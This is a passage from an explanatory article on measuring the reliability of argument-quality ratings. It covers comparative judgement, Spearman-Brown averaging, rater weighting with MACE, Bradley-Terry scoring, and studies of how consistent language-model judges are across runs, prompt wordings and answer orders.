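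The same happened with the 150 exam essays. Adaptive comparisons had a reported reliability of 0.97, against 0.72 for random pairs, but predicted the students' other results slightly less well. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), such concerns led one company, Digital Assess, to make its pairing less adaptive and another, No More Marking, to stop investigating an adaptive system.

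A safer check is to split the judges into two groups, calculate scores from each group separately and correlate them. *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, by Kinnear, Jones and Davies, lists this split-halves method as the other widely used reliability estimate. Each group needs its own pairs, because the halves aren't independent if an adaptive system chooses pairs using everyone's answers. Toledo and colleagues' selection raised agreement in a different way, by pairing arguments that were far apart in quality, but in both cases the reported figure depends on which pairs the raters saw.

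### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair comparison of the two formats would use the same arguments for both and randomly assign raters from one pool to each. One group would answer "How convincing is this argument?" and the other "Which argument is more convincing?", with neither group asked to guess what most people think. Researchers would choose the pairs at random and include pairs of similar quality. They would exclude raters from both groups by the same rules, based on whether the raters read carefully and not on whether they agree with others about quality.

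The results would also need a common measure, such as Benton and Gallacher's pseudo-comparisons. Researchers take two scores from the same rater, see which argument scored higher, and calculate agreement on the same pairs that other raters judged directly. The scale needs several points. If raters can only say yes or no and judge each argument independently, they will give both arguments the same answer in at least half of random pairs.

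Judges should also spend the same amount of time on each format, because comparing two arguments involves reading both. The researchers could then analyse the scores with and without a correction for how strict each judge is. If corrected scores do as well as choices, scoring can provide the same benefit as comparing. Finally, the test needs some arguments whose flaws the researchers already know, such as pairs that differ only in whether a premise supports the conclusion. Otherwise one format could do better only because it makes it easier for judges to use the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer text.

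## Turning many judgments into one score

In IBM's two projects, crowd workers said whether they would recommend an argument for a speech, and they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Both projects still used the answers to score thousands of arguments, because an average can be far more reliable than the individual votes.

### What ten weak votes add up to

For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), Gretz, Friedman and colleagues collected 30,497 short arguments on 71 topics and had ten workers judge each one. Average agreement between workers (κ) was 0.12. To see how stable the scores were, the researchers randomly split each argument's ten votes into two sets of five and calculated a score from each set. The two scores correlated at 0.42.

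The Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, converts such a figure into the reliability of an average of any number of raters. If two single ratings of the same argument correlate at $\rho_1$, the average of $k$ ratings has a reliability of

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

This is the formula for ICC(1,k) from the first section, written in terms of a correlation. Setting $\rho_5$ to 0.42 gives a $\rho_1$ of about 0.13. This should be close to the reported κ of 0.12, and it is, because κ for yes/no answers nearly equals their correlation when raters say yes at similar rates. For all ten votes the formula gives about 0.59, which should be the correlation between the published scores and scores from another ten workers of the same kind.

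| Votes per argument | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the average of the whole pool of raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 28 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 62 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Each extra vote adds less than the one before. Raising the reliability from 0.59 to 0.80 would have taken about 550,000 more votes.

The last column is the square root of the reliability, which shows how closely the score follows the average judgment of the whole rater pool. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) uses the same square root as a ceiling on how well any other score can correlate with a panel's average. The ceiling depends on the size of the panel. For the paper's coherence ratings, it was 0.91 with five crowd workers and 0.89 with three experts, but it would have been only 0.86 with three crowd workers.

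*k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) tested the formula by collecting the same ratings twice. In each round, 13 crowd workers rated how similar the two words in each of 353 pairs were. Single ratings from the two rounds had an α of 0.574, and averages of 13 had an α of 0.940, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts. The test shows that the formula works with real crowds, although word similarity is much easier to agree on than argument quality.

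Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures, since the lower one describes the rating process and the higher one describes the data people use. They point out that nobody has a similar formula for majority votes. The 0.59 therefore doesn't apply if someone turns the ten votes into a single label of "good" or "poor".

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that extra raters would be like the ones already asked. Gretz and colleagues used 600 workers who had agreed well with others in earlier tasks, so the 0.59 is little evidence of how the scores would compare with those of ten people from the general public. The 0.59 is also slightly approximate, because the scores used to calculate the 0.42 gave some workers' votes more weight than others.

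Averaging several ratings can give a reliable score even when some raters are stricter than others, as long as raters are assigned at random. *PainterBench* (2026) describes a set of drawings that received a median of eight ratings each from a pool of 50 people. With differences in strictness counted as error, two ratings of a drawing's creativity correlate at only 0.39, but the average of eight has a reliability of 0.84.

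Raters can even have different ideas of quality. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, prove a similar result for exams, with questions in place of raters. The questions don't all have to measure the same thing if the examiner draws them at random and their errors are uncorrelated. But the paper's simulations show that the formula can be too optimistic for short tests that measure several things. Ten raters with several standards of quality are rather like such a test, so 0.59 may be a little high.

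The assumption is even weaker for a panel of different language models. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to five models from different providers and treats the result as an upper bound. The calculation uses only four of the ten pairwise correlations, those between one model and each of the others.

The formula also counts biases that most raters share as real differences in quality. In Gretz and colleagues' data, judging by length could explain only a small part of the agreement among workers. Length correlated at only 0.21 with the scores, or about 7% of the stable differences between arguments. However, all the arguments were short, with a limit of 210 characters.

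### Giving some raters more weight

A plain average counts everyone equally, including people who click at random. Gretz and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. One is a weighted average:

$$\text{Score}(a) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{yes}} r_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{all}} r_i}$$

The weight $r_i$ is rater $i$'s average κ with other raters who judged at least 50 of the same arguments. Suppose four people vote on an argument, with weights of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and only the first says yes. The plain average is 0.25, but the weighted average is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60.

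The other alternative is MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed it to deal with crowd workers who give quick answers without doing the task. It assumes that each item has one true label. Rater $j$ copies that label with probability $\theta_j$, and otherwise "spams", picking label $a$ with a fixed probability $\xi_j(a)$ whatever the item says. If $A_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s answer on item $i$, the probability that the true label is $t$ is proportional to

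$$\prod_j \Big[\theta_j\,\mathbf{1}(A_{ij}=t) + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(A_{ij})\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}(A_{ij}=t)$ is 1 if the answer is $t$ and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows the values of $\theta$ and $\xi$ in advance. The software starts with random guesses, works out the probable labels, uses those labels to improve its estimates of the raters, and repeats.

One trusted rater can outvote two less trusted ones. Suppose one rater with a $\theta$ of 0.8 answers yes, two raters with a $\theta$ of 0.2 answer no, and all three choose yes or no at random with equal probability when they spam. The probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the correct answer is yes, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is no. The probability that the correct answer is yes is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%.

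MACE also turns modest majorities into near certainty. If all ten raters had a $\theta$ of 0.36, which would give any two of them a κ of about 0.13, a vote of seven to three would produce a score of 0.95, compared with a plain average of 0.70. This is why most MACE scores in the IBM corpus are close to 0 or 1. A score of 0.95 means that the "true" answer to a yes/no question is very probably yes, not that the argument is excellent.

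To compare the methods, Gretz and colleagues sampled pairs of arguments, had seven workers choose the better argument in each pair, and dropped pairs on which fewer than 70% of the workers agreed. The table gives the share of the remaining pairs in which most workers chose the argument with the higher score.

| Difference between the two scores | Weighted average | MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 66% | 64% |
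| 0.25 to 0.50 | 74% | 77% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 90% | 81% |
| Over 0.75 | 100% | 88% |

The weighted average seems better when two arguments' scores are far apart, but fewer than 1% of pairs differ by more than 0.75 on its scale, compared with 19.5% on MACE's. Neither method is much use for ordering arguments with similar scores. The scores put about a third of those pairs in the wrong order, even after the researchers removed the pairs that workers disagreed on most.

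MACE and the weighted average ranked different arguments higher in about 20% of all pairs. In a sample of these pairs, the workers agreed with MACE 55% of the time. If that rate holds for all such pairs, MACE would be right on about two more pairs in every hundred than the weighted average. Both methods did better than a plain average. The workers agreed with MACE in 61% of the pairs where it differed from the plain average, and with the weighted average in 59% of the pairs where that differed.

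This test favours weighting, though, because the workers who judged the pairs came from the same selected group as those who had voted on single arguments. Giving more weight to people who agree with a group should help predict what the group prefers, whether or not the group is right.

### What weighting does to minority views

Weighting raters by how much they agree with others gives a low weight both to people who click at random and to careful raters with unusual opinions. For example, suppose six of ten raters belong to one camp and four to another, and κ is 0.3 between members of the same camp and 0 between members of different camps. Raters then have an average κ of 0.17 in the larger camp and 0.10 in the smaller one. If weights are proportional to average κ, the smaller camp gets 29% of the total weight even though it has 40% of the raters.

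Hovy and colleagues criticise agreement as a measure of competence for a similar reason. Removing the rater who agrees least always raises agreement, however good that rater's work is, and there is no natural point to stop. In three language tasks with known answers, a rater's average κ correlated with accuracy at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. The trustworthiness estimates from the better version of MACE correlated with accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91.

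These tasks, such as judging which of two events came first, had correct answers. MACE assumes that each item has one true label, which may be false for questions such as whether an argument is persuasive. If two camps consistently give opposite answers, MACE can fit this pattern only by rating one camp, usually the smaller, as unreliable.

MACE can sometimes preserve a minority judgment. In *What is the ground truth?* (2021), a study of sound recordings, it kept more labels than a majority vote did, because in some cases it gave more weight to the few annotators who had reported a sound. Annotators get that weight only if they agree with the inferred labels on other recordings. MACE can therefore preserve the judgments of people who notice something others miss, but not those of people who consistently judge by a different standard.

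*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that weighting raters to better predict the majority's label could marginalise minority views more than an ordinary majority vote does. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) goes too far in arguing that high agreement scores require researchers to eliminate dissenting raters or labels. Stab and Gurevych's annotators reached a κ of 0.77 on whether essay paragraphs gave enough evidence, more likely because the guidelines were clear than because dissenters were removed.

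One alternative, proposed in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), is to group raters who agree with each other and model each group separately. Another would be to weight raters by how well they read. The IBM workers also judged which side each argument was on, with an average κ of 0.83, so these judgments could supply the weights.

### From choices to scores

Pairwise choices need a different method, because a plain count of wins is unfair to an argument that happened to face strong opponents. The Bradley-Terry model gives each argument a positive strength $\pi$ and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring argument $i$ to argument $j$ is

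$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

An argument with twice the strength of another should win two out of three comparisons between them. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so researchers can choose any scale. Many report the logarithm of strength, $s = \ln \pi$, instead.

The best estimates are the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets out the derivation. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, the logarithm of the probability of all the choices is

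$$\log L = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\big[\ln \pi_i - \ln(\pi_i + \pi_j)\big]$$

Differentiating with respect to $\pi_i$, setting the result to zero and multiplying by $\pi_i$ gives

$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j (w_{ij} + w_{ji})\,\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

The left side is the number of comparisons that argument $i$ won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model. The estimated strengths therefore make every argument's expected wins equal its actual wins.

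Suppose 15 raters compare each pair of three arguments for the bottle ban: that bottles pollute the land (A), that they hold only filtered tap water (B), and that the companies make a 1000% profit (C). A beats B by 10 votes to 5, B beats C by 10 to 5, and A beats C by 12 to 3. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly. For example, A should win 4/(4+2) of its comparisons with B and 4/(4+1) of those with C, for a total of 10 + 12 = 22 wins, which matches its actual total.

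With more arguments the equations have no direct solution, so software has to approach it in steps. Newman's version starts with any positive strengths and updates each in turn:

$$\text{new strength} = \text{old strength} \times \frac{\text{sum of } P(\text{loss}) \text{ over the argument's wins}}{\text{sum of } P(\text{win}) \text{ over the argument's losses}}$$

The probabilities are calculated from the current strengths, so an unexpected win counts for more than an expected one. If all three strengths start at 1, A's first update is its wins divided by its losses, 22/8 = 2.75. The strengths are in the ratio 3.6 : 2.2 : 1 after one round of updates and 4.1 : 2.0 : 1 after two. In Newman's simulations with 1,000 players, this method took about 12 rounds, compared with about 1,270 for the traditional one.

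The model would have given the same strengths if nobody had compared A with C. A's odds against B are 2 to 1 and so are B's against C, which implies odds of 4 to 1 for A against C. Researchers can therefore leave out many pairs. But the model can't represent circular preferences. If C had beaten A by 10 to 5, each argument would have had 15 wins and all three strengths would have been equal, as if the raters had no preferences.

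### Ties and unbeaten arguments

The simplest way to deal with a tie is to count it as half a win for each argument. Other versions of the model give ties their own probability. In the one Newman uses, which the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, the three possible results have probabilities in the ratio

$$P(i \text{ wins}) : P(\text{tie}) : P(j \text{ wins}) \;=\; \pi_i : 2\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j} : \pi_j$$

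The number $\nu$ controls how common ties are, and a tie is most likely when the arguments are equally strong. An older version, by Rao and Kupper, assumes that raters call a tie when the difference between two arguments is too small to notice.

How ties are counted affects the scores. If one argument beats another 8 times, loses twice and ties twice, counting ties as half wins makes it 3 times as strong as the other (9 to 3). In Rao and Kupper's version it is about 3.2 times as strong, and in Davidson's it is 4 times as strong.

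An argument that wins every comparison gets an infinite strength, because any finite value would make its record less probable. More generally, the model has no solution if some group of arguments never loses to the rest. Newman fixes this by giving each argument one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against an average opponent. This pulls all the strengths towards the middle, most strongly for arguments with few real comparisons.

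### Comparing only some of the pairs

In *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020) used the Bradley-Terry model, with Rao and Kupper's extension for ties, to test how few comparisons are enough. They divide the arguments into equal groups and arrange the groups in a ring. Raters compare each argument with every other argument in its own group and in the two neighbouring groups, so every argument appears equally often. With $n$ arguments in $k$ groups, this takes $3n^2/(2k) - n/2$ comparisons. For 32 arguments in 8 groups, that is 176 of the 496 possible pairs.

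They tested the design on 20 sets of 32 arguments from Habernal and Gurevych's corpus, which has five votes on every pair. For each set, they correlated the scores calculated from all 2,480 votes with the scores calculated from smaller samples of those votes.

| Groups | Pairs compared, one vote each | Share of the 496 pairs | Share of the 2,480 votes | Correlation with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
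| 2 | 496 | 100% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 368 | 74% | 15% | 0.92 |
| 8 | 176 | 35% | 7% | 0.82 |
| 16 | 80 | 16% | 3% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 32 | 6% | 1% | 0.47 |

The sampled votes are part of the full set, which raises these correlations, but a rough calculation suggests only by 0.02 or 0.03.

Spreading votes over many pairs works better than asking several people about the same pair. One vote on each of the 496 pairs gave a correlation of 0.95, while 464 votes with five on each pair gave 0.88. A vote on a new pair helps show how two arguments compare with each other and, indirectly, with the rest, while a repeated vote mostly reduces the noise in one comparison.

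Gienapp and colleagues report savings of "up to 93%" for Webis-ArgQuality-20, a new corpus that they built with 8 groups per topic. Each question took an average of 698 judgments per topic, while five votes on every possible pair would have taken about 10,200. Most of the saving comes from asking one person about each pair instead of five, which saves 80%. Leaving out pairs saves 66% of the judgments that one vote on every pair would take. In the test with 32 arguments, leaving out a similar share of the pairs lowered the correlation from 0.95 to 0.82.

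The corpus has 41,859 judgments of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. Crowd workers chose which of two arguments had the better logical structure, which had the better style and which would be more useful in a debate. Each topic had about 64 arguments, and each argument took part in about 22 comparisons per question. The test had about as many comparisons per argument with 4 groups and half as many with 8, so the accuracy here may be closer to 0.92 than to 0.82.

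Nobody has measured this directly. Each pair has only one vote, so agreement between raters can't be calculated. For each comparison, Webis, the research group behind the corpus, has published the two arguments and the result, but not who the rater was. A researcher could still split the comparisons into two halves and correlate the resulting scores, but couldn't ensure that different people had judged each half.

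Indirect evidence suggests that the scores aren't mostly noise. Logic and style scores correlated at 0.63, and if the errors in the two sets of judgments were independent, their reliabilities must average at least about that much. But scores on all three questions correlated with text length at 0.63 to 0.65. Among texts of more than 100 words, these correlations fell to between 0.28 and 0.37. Gienapp and colleagues conclude that short texts deserved their low scores. That may be right, but removing the short texts also narrows the range of lengths, which would lower the correlation even if workers simply preferred longer texts.

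The design cost $268.54 per question, which is cheap for pairwise comparison, but Gienapp and colleagues estimate that five absolute ratings of every argument would have cost about $150. They expected those ratings to be much worse because earlier studies had found low reliability. But those studies mostly measured the reliability of individual raters, and an average of five ratings would have been more reliable.

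### What a noisy score is good for

A score can be good enough for choosing a group of arguments and still be wrong about many of them. Suppose that scores and quality are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5. The top tenth of arguments by score average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean score, so their quality averages half that, or 0.88 standard deviations above the mean. This is a large improvement over picking at random. Yet only about 32% of them belong in the true top tenth, and about 16% are worse than the average argument. The score ranks two randomly chosen arguments correctly two times in three.

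If raters agree as much as they did in the IBM corpus, two or three yes/no votes per argument would be enough for the score to correlate at about 0.5 with quality, defined here as the average opinion of the whole pool of raters. However, so few votes would leave too many arguments tied at the top to pick out the top tenth. With ten votes, the correlation would be about 0.77. The top tenth by score would then average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean in quality, and the score would order 78% of random pairs correctly. If the pool favours something irrelevant, the selected arguments will have more of that too.

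Gretz and colleagues checked their scores against expert ratings. They divided the corpus into five equal bins by score and drew 100 arguments evenly from them. Three experts, who didn't know which bin an argument came from, rated each one from 1 to 3 on ten of the dimensions in Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy. The top bin had a higher average than the bottom bin on every dimension, with the largest differences in global relevance (0.72 points) and effectiveness (0.64). Scores like these can help a developer choose a few thousand good training examples, but they are too noisy to grade one student's argument.

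## How stable a language model's judgments are

Researchers rarely ask people to rate the same argument twice, because it costs more and people may remember their first answer. Earlier requests don't affect a language model's answer unless the new prompt includes them, so researchers can ask it about one argument fifty times and easily measure its self-consistency, which is how closely its repeated judgments agree.

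Researchers can test a language model's stability in four ways, and a model that is very stable on one test can be unstable on another. They can send the same prompt again, reword the prompt, swap the order of two arguments, or change the response format, for instance by asking for a choice instead of a score. In the statistical model used earlier to separate the causes of disagreement, sending the same prompt again changes only the noise, $e_{ijt}$. Rewording the prompt may also change how strictly the language model scores ($s_j$) and how it reacts to a particular argument ($p_{ij}$). Swapping the order reveals any preference for the first or second position, and changing the format shows whether the language model's scores and choices favour the same arguments.

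### What temperature does to repeat runs

When a language model gives a score, it calculates a probability for each possible score, and the software running the model then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures increase the chance of picking the most likely score, and at 0 the software always picks it.

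Suppose a model gives an argument a 70% probability of scoring 2 and a 30% probability of scoring 3. At a temperature of 1, two runs will match 58% of the time. At 0.3, the probability of a 2 rises to 94% and two runs will match 89% of the time. At 0, they should always match. The model's assessment of the argument is the same in all three cases, so high self-consistency may reflect the temperature setting more than the model.

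A low temperature hides the probabilities a model gives to less likely scores, but those probabilities can be useful. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used four models to score chatbot answers and compared taking the most likely score with averaging all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging identified the better of two answers more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons between the methods. When GPT-4o's most likely scores for two answers were tied, the better answer had the higher average 72% of the time.

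### GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on the Dagstuhl arguments

In 2024, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues published the first study of language models as raters of argument quality. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on the Dagstuhl corpus and left out the newer GPT-4 because it cost much more. They also tried two small versions of Meta's Llama 2, but one produced no scores and the other's scores looked random, with almost no agreement between runs.

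In each prompt, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues gave the model an argument and the definition of one of the fifteen dimensions, and asked for a score from 1 to 3 or "cannot judge". They used four versions of the prompt, two with the experts' definitions and two with the simplified ones written for students. In one version of each pair, they also asked the model to explain its score. They ran every prompt at least three times at a temperature of 0.3 and treated each run as a separate rater.

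| Raters | α, all dimensions together | α, overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Students, keeping the three closest ratings | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5, score only | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5, with explanation | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| PaLM 2, score only | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| PaLM 2, with explanation | 0.76 to 0.78 | 0.77 to 0.78 |

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues conclude that the models rate arguments more consistently than people do. But their human figures measure agreement between different people, while their model figures measure agreement between runs of the same model. Two experts may differ in how strict they are and how they react to an argument, while two runs of one model with the same prompt differ only by random noise, which a temperature of 0.3 keeps small. A fair comparison would need repeat ratings from the experts, which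 the Dagstuhl data lack. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues say it is an unproven hypothesis that repeat runs can stand in for separate annotators, and note that the high agreement between runs may be evidence against it.

PaLM 2's near-perfect figures also exclude many arguments. The model gave no score in about 23% of cases, mostly because Google's content policies blocked arguments that were offensive or about topics such as pornography. GPT-3.5 gave no score in about 1% of cases.

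Asking for an explanation made PaLM 2 much less consistent and GPT-3.5 slightly more consistent, and the study doesn't establish why. Wang and colleagues later found that reasoning before scoring makes a model look more certain. On one benchmark, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probability distribution over scores averaged about 10% of the scale without reasoning and 4% with it. The model gives its score after following one line of reasoning, but another run might follow a different one. But when Wang and colleagues used averaged scores, models were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

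Changing the definitions affected the scores more than rerunning the same prompt. GPT-3.5 gave mostly 2s with the experts' definitions and more 3s with the simplified ones. PaLM 2's ratings with the two sets of definitions had a combined α of 0.77. That figure may pool three score-only runs with each set. If so, a run with one set and a run with the other would have an α of about 0.63, compared with at least 0.98 for two runs with the same prompt.

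### Agreement with people on the easy cases

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compared the models with people using only the arguments on which all three experts, or all three students, had given the same score. PaLM 2 agreed with the human scores more than GPT-3.5 did, with an α of up to 0.71 (for appropriateness and global relevance). With either set of definitions, PaLM 2 tended to agree more with the experts than with the students.

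These figures probably overstate how well the models would do on the whole corpus, since people are more likely to be unanimous about clear cases. The experts were unanimous about overall quality for 134 of 304 arguments and about appropriateness for only 53. PaLM 2's 0.71 for appropriateness isn't comparable with the experts' own α of 0.17, because the test used only arguments on which the experts all agreed, while the 0.17 also covers the ones they disagreed about.

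On local and global sufficiency, GPT-3.5 disagreed with the experts more often than chance would produce (a negative α). PaLM 2 did the same with the students on global sufficiency. The models may have overlooked missing evidence and unanswered objections, or they may have scored less strictly. Few Dagstuhl texts answer objections, so the experts' unanimous scores for global sufficiency were probably mostly 1s. A model that gave nearly all of these texts a 2 would have a negative α even if it ranked them sensibly, and GPT-3.5 did favour 2s when it had the experts' definitions.

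### Do added model ratings improve agreement?

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also claim that adding PaLM 2's ratings to human ones can significantly improve agreement. The table shows how α changed as they added more PaLM 2 runs to the three experts' ratings. The last column gives the calculated α if the added ratings were identical copies of one set of random scores.

| Ratings added | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5, simplified definitions | Copies of random scores |
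|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Two | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Three | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Four | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Five | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

α rises in every column after the first added rating, even when the ratings are worthless, because the copies agree with each other. When raters use the scale in similar ways, α is roughly the average agreement over all pairs of raters. Three experts form three pairs. Adding five PaLM 2 runs makes 28 pairs, and in ten of these PaLM 2 is paired with itself, with an agreement of about 0.98. Those ten pairs account for 0.35 of the final 0.50. The other 18 pairs must average only about 0.23, which is well below the experts' original 0.40. With ten copies of the random scores, α would reach 0.59.

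The first added rating is the more useful test because there are no other ratings from the same model for it to agree with. If a model agreed with the experts as well as they agree with each other, α would stay at 0.40. Adding one PaLM 2 rating lowered it to 0.37, which implies an agreement of about 0.34 between PaLM 2 and an expert. That is a good result for a 2023 model, and the same calculation gives only about 0.16 between a student and an expert. Agreement between GPT-3.5 with the simplified definitions and an expert is about 0.20, yet adding five of its ratings raised α to 0.42. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues mark this rise as significant in their results, although they also write that GPT-3.5's ratings lower agreement.

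For the same reason, the Spearman-Brown formula can't show how much repeat runs make a score more accurate. Averaging fifty runs of one model makes the score more repeatable, but it does not remove mistakes that the model makes every time.

### Repeat runs of later models

Newer models vary widely in self-consistency. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured agreement between three runs of each model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for testing chatbots. Agreement (α) was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3, and even Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Stability also depended on the criterion. When rating summaries, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were very consistent about coherence but not about fluency.

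Judgments of persuasion were steadier in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which used online posts and replies that challenged them. Each model's agreement with itself over three runs, measured by Fleiss' κ (a version of κ for more than two raters), was 0.739 to 0.900 for seven of the eight models and 0.438 for the other, MiniMax-M2.5. Newer models weren't always more stable, since GPT-5.5 had a κ of 0.835 and the much older GPT-4o-mini had 0.900.

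*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) repeated 200 evaluations five times and measured the share of runs that matched the most common result. The average was 92%, with 96% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 95% for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. If there are only two possible results, coin tosses would average 69% on this measure, because the most common result always includes at least three of the five runs. The models scored far higher, but each model's figure comes from only 15 to 25 evaluations.

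A technical fault can also make models' judgments look perfectly consistent. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) sent models the same judging prompts several times, but the service relaying the prompts returned a stored copy of an earlier response in 99.8% of cases. Anand caught the problem because the responses had identical ID numbers.

### Consistent but wrong

A model can score consistently without being reliable. The clearest evidence comes from *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), which tested two small models that can run on a personal computer. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored each of 300 short answers three times, from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their average scores correlated at only 0.275 (LLaMA) and 0.340 (Qwen) with the average of nine people's ratings, and LLaMA's scores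 were 23 points too high on average.

There was too little random noise to explain such low correlations, so more runs wouldn't have helped. LLaMA was the more consistent of the two judges, but its ratings were further from the human ones. The people in this study agreed far more than people usually do about arguments, with an average correlation of 0.967 between two raters. The bad answers may have been obvious, because the answers came from a small, old model (GPT-2) and some of the questions were about facts or mathematics. That makes the judges' errors more serious, but it also makes the task unlike rating arguments.

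*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested twelve open models on replies to hateful posts, using three styles of prompt and four dimensions of quality. An extreme result came from four of the models, which gave every reply a score of 1 in 47 of their 48 combinations of model, prompt style and dimension, so those scores carried no information about which replies were better.

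### Rewording the prompt and swapping the order

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) is the most detailed study of repeated judgments. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two chatbot answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the most common verdict for that question. The median was lower, at 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but the figure was above 20% on eight questions for each model.

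Yagubyan then rewrote the prompt without changing its meaning and tested ten questions with both models, 20 times with each prompt. The majority winner changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of question and model. Some of those changes could have happened without any rewording, because a majority of 20 votes is unstable when the two answers are close. Yagubyan did not run a second set of 20 with the original prompt, so we can't tell how often that happens.

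Researchers need to vary the prompt and model as well as the run, because stable results across runs can hide other sources of error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated data. Repeat runs of one model with one prompt had an α of 0.93, but a similar coefficient that also counted differences between prompts and models as error was only 0.74. Extra runs hardly improved the second coefficient, while spreading the same number of requests over several prompts and models improved it most. Because the data are simulated, these figures aren't evidence about real models.

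Order effects are larger than many of the differences people want to measure. Anand had four models compare other AI systems' answers with those of a fixed baseline system, in both orders. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the gap was 25 points. The median improvement claimed in 53 published comparisons of this kind was only 7 points, so showing the new system's answers first could alone produce an apparent improvement of that size.

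Yagubyan also reports a preference for the first position, with GPT-4o-mini favouring answer A on 21 of 29 questions. However, the paper describes A both as the answer that came first and as the one GPT-4o-mini wrote, so the model may have favoured its own answers. The order also varied at random between runs, so some of the 13.6% may come from order effects instead of noise. Order effects could also help explain why the verdicts still varied at a temperature of 0, by 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to how OpenAI's servers process requests.

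The usual remedy for order effects is to ask in both orders and average the results, but accuracy depends heavily on when the averaging happens. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B compare answers in both orders, with ties allowed. Combining its two final verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7%, while averaging the underlying probabilities before picking a winner gave 73.1%. When the two verdicts conflicted, the model was usually more confident in the correct one.

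### Scores against choices

People seemed to agree more when comparing two arguments than when scoring them one at a time, although much of the gap came from how researchers had set up the tasks. Early evidence suggested that comparison helps models too. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) wanted GPT-3.5 to judge web documents so that they could select good ones for training other language models. To test it, they ranked ten documents by writing style and measured its agreement with their ranking. Kendall's τ was 0.79 when GPT-3.5 chose between pairs of documents and 0.61 when it scored each from 1 to 10. The pairwise choices also varied less over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.06.

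This test is very small. Ten documents form 45 pairs, so if there are no ties, the difference between the two values of τ amounts to only about four pairs. Each document also took part in nine comparisons but got only one score per run, so the choices drew on more judgments. Wettig and colleagues later collected choices for 250,000 pairs per question, using both orders and averaging several responses to each.

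The main evidence for scores over pairwise choices is *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025). Four open models first judged pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its content. The losing answer became the winner in about 35% of cases when the models chose between the two answers, but in only about 9% when they scored each answer from 1 to 7. The pairwise results were averaged over both orders of the answers, so a preference for one position can't explain the gap.

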